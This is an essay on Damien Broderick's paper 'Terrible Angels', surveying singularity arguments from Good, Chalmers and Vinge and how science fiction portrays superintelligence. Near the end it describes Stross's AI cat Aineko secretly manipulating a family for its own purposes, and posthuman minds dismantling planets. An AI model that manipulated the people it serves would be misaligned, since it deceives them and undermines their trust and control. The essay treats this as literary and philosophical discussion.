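# Damien Broderick's "Terrible Angels": how science fiction imagines the singularity

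## The paper, its author and the article it responds to

"Terrible Angels: The Singularity and Science Fiction" is a paper by the Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick (1944–2025). It appeared in 2012 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, volume 19, numbers 1–2, pages 20–41. The singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually produced by minds greater than human, becomes too fast or too strange for earlier expectations to hold. Science fiction writers have told stories about such change since at least the 1930s, and Broderick surveys these stories. He also asks whether a writer can describe a future that, in his view, nobody can form reasoned expectations about.

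The paper belongs to a symposium of commentaries on David Chalmers's article *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argued that once machines more intelligent than people exist, far more intelligent ones will probably follow. Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, lists thirteen commentaries in the issue. Broderick's is the only one with science fiction in its title, and at 22 pages it is the third longest, behind Barry Dainton's on simulated worlds and Marcus Hutter's on whether intelligence can explode.

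### Broderick and *The Spike*

Broderick began publishing fiction at 20, according to the reviewer Rich Horton in Black Gate's *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), and went on to write criticism and popular science. His academic work began with a doctorate from Deakin University in Australia. The biographical article *Damien Broderick* describes his dissertation, *Frozen Music*, as a comparison of how scientific, literary and science-fictional texts make meaning.

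*Reading by Starlight* (1995) may be Broderick's most influential critical book, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Broderick, Damien*. In it he introduced the term "megatext" to science fiction criticism, meaning the common pool of story forms, words and images that almost every science fiction story draws on. The idea suits a survey because it leads a critic to treat a device such as the runaway machine as something writers take from one another and alter.

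*The Spike* came out in Australia in 1997 and in a revised US edition in 2001. Broderick calls it the first book-length treatment of the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's much better known *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. "The Spike" is Broderick's own name for the singularity, after the line on a graph of scientific progress that climbs slowly and then rises almost vertically. According to the publisher's page for the book, machines will become more intelligent than people, engineers will assemble food and building materials from microscopic components, and people will become effectively immortal, either by copying their minds into machines or by remaking their bodies so that they no longer get sick or age. The publisher also claims that even science fiction writers have been too timid to imagine such a future, which is odd given Broderick's long survey of writers who tried.

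Broderick also wrote fiction about the singularity himself. In 2003 the Australia Council, the national arts funder, awarded him a grant to do so. In his author's note in Awret's *The Singularity* (2016), the book that reprints the symposium, he describes *The White Abacus*, *Transcension* and the pair *Godplayers* and *K-Machines* as post-Singularity novels. He also says there that he doubts he will survive until the singularity, though he does not rule it out. He died in Portugal on 19 April 2025, aged 80.

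Broderick also held that the idea originated in science fiction. In a 2005 interview with Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, he said that the Singularity "did come out of a science fiction writer's head", meaning the American novelist Vernor Vinge. This is close to right for the word in its present sense, which Vinge introduced in a 1983 opinion article. But Chalmers points to an earlier use, in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about how accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The mechanism that Chalmers puts at the centre of the subject comes from a statistician.

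### An earlier "Terrible Angels"

Broderick had used the title before, for "Terrible Angels: Science Fiction and the Singularity", the last of the thirteen essays in Sandison and Dingley's academic collection *Histories of the Future* (Palgrave, 2000). For the journal he swapped the two halves of the subtitle and kept the subject. He had therefore written about science fiction and the singularity a decade before the Chalmers article to which this paper responds.

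The chapter received little attention in at least one specialist journal. Evans (2002), in *Searching for Gems in Future History*, reviewed the collection for *Science Fiction Studies* and discussed only the three essays he thought especially good and the three he thought poor. He called the rest, including Broderick's, "either of moderate interest or largely off-topic".

Both titles seem to echo the first of Rainer Maria Rilke's *Duino Elegies* (1923), in which the poet calls every angel terrible and imagines dying in the embrace of a much stronger being. If Broderick intended the echo, it suits minds as far above people as Rilke's angels are.

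### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

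Chalmers fills in the steps. Suppose that people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed this machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. The whole idea depends on this recursion, in which each generation of minds designs a more capable one. Chalmers adds that the sequence follows only if every machine does what it is capable of doing.

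A second idea often accompanies this one. If processors double in speed every two years, and machines of human-level intelligence take over designing them, each doubling also speeds up the designers. The second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

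Either explosion could happen without the other. If they happen together, with each generation twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within those four years. Chalmers does not expect this, because physics sets limits, but he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near them.

These ideas give "singularity" several meanings, which Chalmers separates. In a loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it is the point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers adopts a moderate sense, which he considers the core one, in which Good's recursion leads to an intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion. Broderick's Spike is nearer the loose sense, because he describes science and technology in general as accelerating. A story can depict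 that acceleration without any machine designing a better machine.

### Chalmers's four lines

Chalmers thought that Good's reasoning deserved a form in which opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. In slightly compressed wording, it runs:

1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
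4. So there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

Here AI means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. (The symposium's editor, the physics teacher Uziel Awret, replaced the mouse with ants when he summarised the argument in his *Introduction* (2012), and Stephen Cave, reviewing the symposium in *AI vs IQ*, used an earthworm.) All three definitions assume that one can measure intelligence and compare it across very different systems. Chalmers admits that a critic might reject this assumption, which he adopts at first as a simplification.

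Chalmers keeps his time scales deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters", so it also means roughly within centuries. Earlier writers had been bolder. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, which had already passed when Chalmers wrote. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from hardware, because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one-half.

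A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could do this by wrecking the technology, and so could a decision by people or their machines that a singularity would be bad and that research towards it must stop. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, since his conclusion would then be close to trivial, namely that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Under his definition, a critic who thinks that the capacity itself will run out cannot appeal to defeaters and has to reject one of the premises.

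Chalmers argues for each premise separately. For the first, he says that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour), and that such an emulation would count as AI. He also argues that since evolution, a mechanical process without foresight, has already produced human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it too.

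Some philosophers deny that an emulated brain would understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers sets that dispute aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. A system that behaved like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life.

The second premise assumes that the method that produces AI will probably be one that people can extend, as they can improve a program or run a learning procedure for longer. The third premise is Good's recursion. As Awret's summary brings out, it also requires every gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain in intelligence brought a smaller gain in design ability than the last, successive generations would still improve, but the explosion would die out. Much of the dispute over the argument is about this requirement, because the definition of intelligence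 doesn't guarantee that it is met.

Chalmers discusses the likelihood of a singularity only in the first part of his article. In the second he considers how people might shape the outcome, by giving machines suitable values or by confining them to a simulated world. In the third he considers what place would remain for people, and whether someone would survive moving their mind into a computer.

### How the commentaries came about

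Chalmers complained that academics had neglected the singularity. Most discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities, and he suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put scholars off. The symposium was partly meant to remedy this. Awret says that he and Chalmers were talking at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a plenary lecture on the singularity. They agreed that the lecture would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, in which people from many fields would comment on a written version and Chalmers would respond. Awret lists philosophers, AI researchers, biologists and science fiction writers among the people they had in mind.

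The commentaries, some invited and some unsolicited, filled two special issues. Awret, the symposium's editor, opened his introduction to the first with Good and Vinge, then turned to the fiction writers who had explored the idea earlier: John W. Campbell in the story "The Last Evolution" (1932), Robert A. Heinlein in the essay "Where To?" (1952) and Isaac Asimov in "The Last Question" (1956). He relied on Broderick for the idea's history in science fiction, and referred readers to Broderick's article in a footnote to Heinlein's date.

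Imprint Academic reprinted the whole exchange in 2016 as a book edited by Awret, also titled *The Singularity*. According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2017), the book opens with Chalmers's article as a "target essay", continues with twenty-six chapters of response, and ends with Chalmers's reply to the contributors, who range from believers to scoffers.

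## Can a story describe a future that cannot be foreseen?

Broderick opens "Terrible Angels" by supposing that Vinge is right that accelerating science and technology are rushing people into a singularity. If so, Broderick writes, technological time is a series of S-curves rather than an arrow or a cycle, two images he takes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould for history that runs one way and history that repeats. An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as a technology matures. In Broderick's picture, a new and faster curve takes over each time an old one flattens.

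Broderick concludes that beyond the Spike there is "no pattern of reasoned expectation to be mapped", a condition he calls opacity. He contrasts this with the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. Writers could deplore a reactor accident in advance because they knew roughly what a reactor was and how it might fail. Beyond the Spike, they would have no such knowable disaster to warn against.

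Broderick still allows writers two ways to write about the singularity. They can tell stories about the accelerating change that leads up to it, and they can use myth and advanced science to guess at what lies beyond it. Stories about the approach are easy to reconcile with opacity, since they take place before the point at which expectations fail. Guesses about what lies beyond are harder to reconcile with it, because a guess that relies on science is already partly a reasoned expectation. Whether such guesses are possible therefore depends largely on how strictly Broderick means "opacity", and on whether accelerating change leads to opacity at all.

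### Stine's speed curve

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, described progress in this way before Broderick, who cites him in a footnote. Stine's article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" came out in May 1961. In an excerpt titled *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he plots the top speed of vehicles against the date. A horse reaches about 30 miles per hour. Trains climb from 10 in 1830 to 128 in 1905, and aeroplanes from 30 in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in 1952. Each vehicle's curve rises sharply and levels off at a practical limit, then a vehicle built on a new principle takes over, and the combined curve gets steeper and steeper.

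Stine had some reason to trust it. He reports that US Air Force officers drew the same curve in 1953 and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when Sputnik did. Science fiction writers, himself included, had underestimated the pace of change, generally expecting space flight around 1975 and a Moon landing around the end of the century.

He then extended the curve, which became vertical in 1982. He therefore predicted that vehicles with people aboard would reach "near-infinite speeds" by that year, and worried that this might be too cautious. His other curves led him to expect that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He admitted he had no idea how vehicles would reach such speeds, but wrote that people may learn from a trend curve what to expect without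 learning how it will happen.

In *State of the Art*, Stine (1985) returned to the theme with much milder forecasts, under the title "Science Fiction is Still Too Conservative!". When Broderick asked him in 1996 for his current assessment, Stine did not address the failed predictions and replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative".

The anecdote counts against both men. Stine used the same curve for space flight, where he was right that writers had been timid, and for speed in general, where he was badly wrong. The curve worked in 1953, when engineers were already developing the rockets that would continue it, but it failed for 1982 because nobody had a vehicle to come after the rocket. Broderick (1997), in a passage from *The Spike* that he posted to a mailing list, called Stine's curves "totally bogus" because they joined four or five quite different histories. He pointed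 out that although athletes break records every year, no runner will ever cover a mile in a tenth of a second.

Broderick's own series of S-curves also joins different technologies, so the criticism applies to him too. He did not think the criticism was fatal. In a message to the same list, Broderick (1996) suggested that some of Stine's projections might need another 50 or 100 years. Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, had just checked them one by one and was about as forgiving. He noted that population growth had levelled off in many countries and that no computer of 1970 matched a human mind, but he thought Stine might be "more right than wrong" in outline.

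### When does a series of S-curves become a spike?

An invented example shows what Stine's curve needed to become vertical. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last on some scale of progress: 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. In a steady series, each technology reaches its ceiling 20 years after the one before. In a shortening series, the first gap is 20 years and each later gap is half the previous one.

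| Ceiling reached | Steady series | Shortening series |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | year 0 | year 0 |
| 100 | year 20 | year 20 |
| 1,000 | year 40 | year 30 |
| 10,000 | year 60 | year 35 |
| 100,000 | year 80 | year 37.5 |
| 1,000,000 | year 100 | year 38.75 |

The steady series gives tenfold growth every 20 years, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 12% a year. Its values become enormous but never infinite. In the shortening series, the gaps add up to 40 years because each is half the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. After *n* gaps the date is year 40 × (1 − ½ⁿ), so the tenth gap ends about two weeks before year 40, with progress at 100 billion. Progress passes every finite level before year 40, and after that the formula has no value. The shrinking gaps cause this rather than the tenfold ceilings, since the total would still become infinite in year 40 if each ceiling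 were only 10 units higher than the last.

Broderick's Spike could depict either series. In *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 online debate, he called the curve exponential, which suggests the steady series. But a steady series has no spike at any particular date. The two decades before year 100 look steep on a graph that ends there, but flat on one that ends in year 200. As Stine knew, plotting the curve with a logarithmic vertical scale distinguishes the two series. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on that scale, but Stine's speed curve still bent upwards.

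In the same debate, Broderick said that a number of scientists expected the Spike around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. For a spike to have a date, the gaps must shorten, but they need not shorten forever. If they shrank from 20 years to a few months and then stayed there, the graph would have a real bend, but nothing on it would become infinite.

There is some evidence that doubling times have shortened over the very long run. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its early doublings took millennia, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Heinz von Foerster's population model, which the Slate Star Codex essay *1960* explains, suggests how the limits to growth can rise. For example, an island's coconuts feed 100 people, better farming raises the limit to 200, and fishing raises it into the thousands. But the software designer Alexander Chislenko, another contributor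 to the 1998 debate, observed that population growth had followed an explosive curve for a time and then slowed. People then plotted energy use, which also slowed, and moved on to space travel and computing. Chislenko suspected that people notice whichever quantity is about to peak.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis uses the same curves as Broderick to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that every natural process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve, which rules out runaway growth. This is a good objection to extending a single curve, but Broderick already grants that each one flattens. To refute him, Modis has to show that the whole series of curves flattens too, and when. That is difficult to do while growth is still steep. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that S-curves fitted to past data usually predict the future poorly unless the data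 run well past the point where growth begins to slow.

### Vinge's wall and Campbell's letter

Stine had no cause that would keep the gaps shrinking, but Vinge (1993) supplied one in *Technological Singularity*. He argued that minds greater than human would speed up progress, and that Good's recursion could then produce still greater minds at ever shorter intervals. He compared this with the change from natural selection, which has to test things in the world, to human thought, which can test them in the head thousands of times faster.

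The economist Robin Hanson objected in the 1998 debate that the easiest improvements come first. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up the growth in computer power, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder. But in 1998 computers were still helping human engineers, while Vinge was writing about minds that would replace them.

Broderick's "opacity" seems to come from this essay. Vinge thought that science fiction writers had perhaps felt the first concrete impact of the singularity, because writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to real science, write specific stories about what technology may do. They could once set their most extravagant ideas millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. More and more, Vinge wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future".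 Even a civilisation spread over several planets now seemed to belong to posthumans, beings descended from people or made by them but too different to count as human.

Vinge had run into this problem himself as a beginner. His first story was about a person with computer-enhanced intelligence. According to the blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), his sister persuaded him to put it aside and write about a chimpanzee. That story became "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in 1966. When he later submitted the story about the human, it was rejected by John W. Campbell, the author of "The Last Evolution" and by then the field's most famous editor. The Lifeboat Foundation, citing Vinge's own account in a story collection, gives the wording of the letter as "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

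The chimpanzee worked as a hero because its enhancement brought it up towards the reader's level. An enhanced human goes past both reader and author, so the author has to invent thoughts they cannot have. This difficulty does not depend on how fast the world changes. It would be just as great in a story about one superhuman mind in a medieval village where nothing else ever changed.

### From speed to opacity

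Vinge distinguished speed from superhuman intelligence. He wrote that a mind that only thought faster than people would be "weakly" superhuman, and he doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. He considered minds of a different order the essence of the singularity. Without them, he thought, people would get a glut of new technology that they never properly absorbed.

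In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge explained the difference between a future that is hard to predict and one that is impossible to understand. Mark Twain could hardly have predicted the twenty-first century, but if someone brought him here, he would understand it within a day or two. Nobody could explain it to a goldfish. So a century of rapid invention had not made the world unintelligible to someone like Twain.

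Broderick's opening mixes two reasons why the future might be unforeseeable. He argues from S-curves, which describe the pace of technology, but cites Vinge, whose argument depends on superhuman minds. Broderick may have taken those minds for granted. Without them, his premise supports a more modest conclusion, which Broderick (2002), in *Heinlein (1946) on the Singularity*, found in a 1946 letter by Robert A. Heinlein. Heinlein wrote that if peace lasted, technical progress would accelerate so much that only short-range predictions could be reasonably accurate.

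The shortening series shows why Heinlein's claim is plausible. A ten-year forecast made in year 0 covers half the gap before the next technology, so it mostly concerns technology that already exists. The same forecast made in year 30 has to cover every later technology in the series. Faster change therefore reduces how far ahead people can forecast well. They can still form reasoned expectations, because they can look a little way ahead and some facts hold whichever technology comes next.

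Several contributors to the 1998 debate, reprinted in an anthology as Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, made this point more strongly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that near-vertical progress and superintelligence might both arrive, but doubted that unpredictability would follow. He thought we could expect a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and to keep the values its makers gave it unless they had blundered. He also noted that if the singularity were totally unpredictable, nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well.

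Hanson saw a "fog of possibilities" rather than a wall. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, as people can. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that prediction has only ever required grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others, not certainty. Physics supplies such grounds, since if relativity forbids signals faster than light, superintelligences cannot send them either.

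Nielsen's argument helps Broderick with his guesses about what lies beyond the slope, but it also weakens the claim that the future is opaque. Broderick had taken a milder view in that debate, where he called Vinge's singularity "just a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies". He also quoted the futurist Anders Sandberg's complaint that people who declare the future unpredictable stop thinking about it, much as believers do when they appeal to the will of God. The milder view is easier to defend than the opening of "Terrible Angels", and it leaves more for fiction to describe.

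None of this answers Campbell. A reader may know that a superintelligence will need energy and cannot travel faster than light, and still have no idea what one would say in conversation. Vinge recalled a friend in robotics who accepted everything about the singularity except its unintelligibility. The friend thought it would be intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as he intended to do. A character could do that too, but the author still has to write with ordinary human intelligence, for readers with the same limits.

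### Popper's objection

Predicting the Spike at all is also a problem. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished technological prediction from prophecy. He called it prophecy to predict an event that people can do nothing to prevent, such as a typhoon. Technological predictions are about what people must do to get a certain result, such as how to build a shelter that will withstand the typhoon. Popper rejected large-scale prophecies about history because its course depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know future discoveries in advance.

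Mark Silcox applies the distinction in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*. He observes that many writers treat the singularity as the natural result of broad patterns in history, which is the kind of claim Popper attacked. They also see it as both a product of human ingenuity and a sign of permanent limits on human reason. Silcox therefore places speculation about it somewhere between technological prediction and prophecy.

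This is awkward for Broderick's first premise. The claim that new S-curves will keep replacing old ones depends on discoveries that nobody has made. If those discoveries are unforeseeable, so is the slope leading up to the Spike, and Broderick cannot be confident about that slope while denying that anyone can see past the Spike. His "what if" partly protects him, because he supposes the acceleration rather than asserting it. But Popper's reasoning also implies that the future would be unforeseeable without any acceleration, since one unexpected discovery in a century can ruin a long-range forecast, however slowly everything else changes.

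AI forecasting now offers a practical test of whether people can foresee the future during very rapid change. METR (November 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the largely software tasks AI can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), a forecasting group, gave dated forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. Others debate such forecasts with reasons, and the Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who expects AI progress to level off should produce a model of when and why. People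 living through very rapid change therefore do form reasoned expectations, so the future is not opaque to them in the strict sense. Heinlein's version holds up better, since the AI Futures Project had to move its dates sharply closer. All these forecasts concern rates and dates. Nobody can work out from a doubling time what people will do all day, or what they will quarrel about, once machines do the research, and a novelist has to decide both before writing the first scene.

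## The stories and the devices they use

After its opening argument, "Terrible Angels" mostly summarizes stories about the singularity and about people remaking themselves, according to *Damien Broderick paper*, a reader's online comment. Broderick covers Campbell's "The Last Evolution", in which machines design a superintelligent machine to fight off alien invaders, as well as fiction by Vinge and *Accelerando* (2005), a novel by the British writer Charles Stross. In his opening sentence, he credits the idea of the singularity to two works by Vinge, dated 1986 and 1993. The 1993 work is the essay about the opaque wall, and the 1986 work is presumably the novel *Marooned in Realtime*.

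If a writer ignores Campbell's warning and tries to show superior thinking directly, readers can't tell whether a thought is too deep for them to follow or makes no sense. A. E. van Vogt tried this in *The World of Null-A* (1945), which features a "non-Aristotelian" logic. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the leaps in this logic as often incomprehensible and, on the face of it, rather silly.

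Most writers therefore avoid directly showing the superior mind or the age it creates. The *Singularity* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists several ways to do this. Its list is easier to apply than the scheme of *Digital Rapture* (2012), an anthology that James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel edited and divided into four parts, with titles such as "The Posthuman" and "Across the Event Horizon". Gizmodo's reviewer admired the book but had trouble telling the parts apart.

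### The event left offstage

In *Marooned in Realtime*, the characters miss the singularity because they are inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stops. Someone can enter a bobble set to last a thousand years and step out with no sense that time has passed. A few hundred people entered bobbles at different dates, some by choice and some as victims of a crime, and came out to find everyone else gone.

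The plot is a murder mystery. The survivors jump forward together in long stages, and somebody arranges for one woman to stay outside when the rest jump. She lives alone for decades and dies as a result of being left behind. The story covers about 50 million years, and *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* praises Vinge for conveying that span on a human scale, through believable new species, reshaped continents and the slowing of the Earth's rotation.

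The bobbles also let Vinge bring the reader close to the event. People who left later have better machines, so the survivors' equipment shows how technology accelerated. The last to leave can describe colleagues linked so closely by computers that they nearly shared their thoughts, but none of the survivors saw what happened next. They argue over whether humanity rose to some higher state, destroyed itself or fell to an alien attack. Vinge hints at the first answer but doesn't settle it.

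An empty planet looks the same whichever of them is right, so the novel can show how much is missing but not that what happened was beyond human understanding. The reader has to take that on trust. The survivors are less intimidated than Vinge's essay might suggest. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' description of the series, they missed the singularity and must work out how to reach it themselves.

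Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) is set long after an AI singularity has scattered people across the stars. It takes place on a backward colony, where telephones fall from the sky and the voices on them offer people whatever they want in exchange for information. Fourmilab's review calls even the aftermath of a singularity a daunting subject, but Stross can describe the resulting chaos in detail because the people caught up in it are ordinary.

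Other writers end their stories before the takeoff. The Encyclopedia gives David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005) and Sue Lange's *We, Robots* (2007) as examples. Such stories can show the strain of approaching change but not where it leads. Frank Herbert removed the cause of a takeoff in *Dune* (1965), in which people banned thinking machines long ago, so he could write about a far-future empire run by human beings.

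Vinge solved the problem geographically in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). He divided the galaxy into zones where the laws of nature allow different levels of intelligence. Superhuman minds can exist only in the outermost zone, and ordinary people trade, fight and travel further in. He had to change physics to write about a galactic civilisation of ordinary people, which suggests how seriously he already took the problem. In his essay the following year, he assigned such civilisations to posthumans.

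### The climb, generation by generation

*Accelerando* follows one family through the years that *Marooned in Realtime* leaves out. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) calls it the quintessential novel of the singularity. The novel is a fixup, assembled from nine stories that first appeared separately. Stross spent five years on the stories, which are arranged in three parts.

Manfred Macx, the first of the family, lives in the early twenty-first century. He thinks up profitable ideas, gives them away and lives on what the people he has made rich give him in thanks. His glasses run software that does much of his remembering and planning, and when a thief in Edinburgh steals them he hardly knows who he is. The first uploads, minds copied from brains into software, are Californian spiny lobsters. By the time of the theft they have already left Earth, and Manfred has helped them get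 away from people.

Between scenes, Stross inserts short bulletins on the state of the world. In one, machines now do most of the thinking on the planet, and there are ten microprocessors for every person, a number that doubles every fourteen months. At that rate there would be about 3,800 per person ten years later. The bulletins let Stross describe this growth, which no character could see from a street in Edinburgh, and keep the scenes about the family.

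Manfred's daughter Amber escapes her controlling mother, Pamela, by going to Jupiter, where she rules a small state called the Ring Imperium. She and her friends then send copies of themselves to a brown dwarf, a failed star, three light-years away. Their ship is a gemstone the size of a Coke can, pushed by lasers in the solar system. Three years after they arrive, the lasers shut down without warning and strand them. Stross doesn't need to describe what has happened to the solar system, because the silence is frightening enough.

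Kirkus Reviews describes the aliens they meet as con artists who prey on naive travellers. Amber's more important discovery is computronium, matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible. Intelligent machines around the star have been turning everything within reach into it. HiLobrow's *Hadron Age SF (42)* describes this as the inevitable outcome of a singularity in any solar system.

Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* describes a scene in which travellers on a starship pass the time in a simulation of a 300-year-old Amsterdam pub. A journalist asks three of them whether they believe in the Singularity, and they cannot agree, even though they are bodiless software themselves. One dates it to 1969, when two computers first exchanged data over the network that became the internet. His view is plausible, since people living through a gradual change may never notice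 the moment it began. The Encyclopedia reports that some commentators similarly think a version of the singularity has already happened, because earlier generations could not have predicted today's networked life.

Back home, the Amber who stayed behind has had a son, Sirhan, who lives in a habitat floating in Saturn's upper atmosphere. Posthuman minds descended from uploaded people and automated companies are taking the inner planets apart for computronium. The remaining humans call these minds the Vile Offspring, and nobody can join their economy and stay human. The last three stories bring the whole family together to escape the solar system while they can.

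Each generation has less control over events. Manfred helps to start the changes, Amber survives them by travelling, and Sirhan, a historian, mostly studies them. The people stop advancing about halfway through the book while the machines continue, and Stross never writes a scene from the Vile Offspring's point of view. The Encyclopedia likewise observes that his characters can upload themselves and return from the dead, yet stay recognisably human and witness the singularity from outside.

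The method is very good at showing how people who live near superintelligence lose their savings, their homes and finally their planet. It is weaker on the superintelligence itself. Stross explains it through debt, fraud and family lawsuits, which makes the book funny but probably makes the Vile Offspring seem more like large companies than real superintelligences would be. The Los Angeles Review of Books reviewer of *Digital Rapture* was more impressed, and thought "Nightfall", the chapter about the stranded ship, was one of the few stories to convey the full strangeness of a singularity.

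Fourmilab's *Books by Stross, Charles* observes that Stross's scenario is essentially the one in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, with additions to make it more interesting. Stross's main contribution was the characters who have to live through it.

One superintelligence may appear from the start of *Accelerando*. Aineko, Manfred's robot cat, begins as a pet and becomes more capable with every upgrade. In the last story it visits Manni, a child whose family has deliberately given him an old-fashioned human upbringing, and tells him not to panic. The comment on Broderick's paper praises his account of the book but adds that the cat is obviously narrating the whole thing. If so, a much greater mind has chosen to explain events to people through familiar talk of debts and divorces. Readers would also have a reason to distrust the account, since Aineko has been manipulating the family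 for its own purposes.

In the acknowledgements to *Accelerando*, Stross names Broderick among the people who read and commented on early drafts, so Broderick was not a detached reader of the novel.

### The observer left behind

A writer can also tell the story through a character whom the change has passed by or has only raised to the reader's level. The Encyclopedia's examples include the chimpanzee in Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" and James White's "The Conspirators" (1954), in which a cat and some rodents on a spaceship become intelligent before the human crew do.

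Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) applies the idea to a whole planet. As Johnson explains in *Think fast*, the Earth has been passing for millions of years through a cosmic field that slows certain electrical and chemical processes, and when it leaves the field, every brain on the planet suddenly works better. Nobody designs the improvement, and it happens only once. A farmhand with an intellectual disability ends up roughly as intelligent as the reader. His employer and the other workers drift away because farming now bores them, and he stays to run the place with animals that have also become cleverer. Through him the reader sees what the change does to a farm. The reader can follow everything he thinks, while Anderson can only hint at the thoughts of the people who left.

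Daniel Keyes went further in "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), a series of progress reports by a man with an intellectual disability who has an experimental operation. His spelling and grammar improve as his intelligence rises, then decay when the effect wears off. None of these stories comes closer to showing intelligence grow from the inside. The method works partly because most of the rise happens below or near the reader's level. At his peak, the man is a brilliant scientist, and Keyes knew how scientists write. The method would fail for a mind as far above a scientist as a scientist is above a mouse.

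In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), a researcher engineers intelligent cells, which spread and absorb most of the people in North America. A few people are immune, including a young woman who wanders through a New York where everybody she knew has dissolved into something else. Paul Melko's *Singularity's Ring* (2008) is set long after most of humanity has gone. Its hero is a group of five teenagers who think together as one person. *Fantasy & Science Fiction* describes their predicament as that of a species that is "just leftover tech from someone else's Singularity".

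These observers help the reader feel the loss by showing the people left behind and the places the change has emptied. But they cannot say what happened to those who left. Neither the woman in New York nor the survivors in *Marooned in Realtime* can tell a higher form of life from mass death. Bear gets round this by adding a scientist who carries the cells in his body and can talk with them. The cells then have to speak in terms he understands, which brings back Campbell's problem.

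### Gods, angels and threats

Some writers do show the superior mind directly, as a power that people worship, obey or fight. The singularity has long been compared with religion. A character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. The Encyclopedia describes the usual outcome in these stories as transcendence without the mysticism.

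MacLeod's own posthumans live on Jupiter and are a threat. The narrator belongs to a force that guards everyone else against them. She is convinced they are only programs imitating minds, and wants to destroy them with comets. The reader learns much more about how a person might justify such an attack than about whether she is right. That uncertainty suits the novel, because its characters have to decide whether to kill minds they cannot understand.

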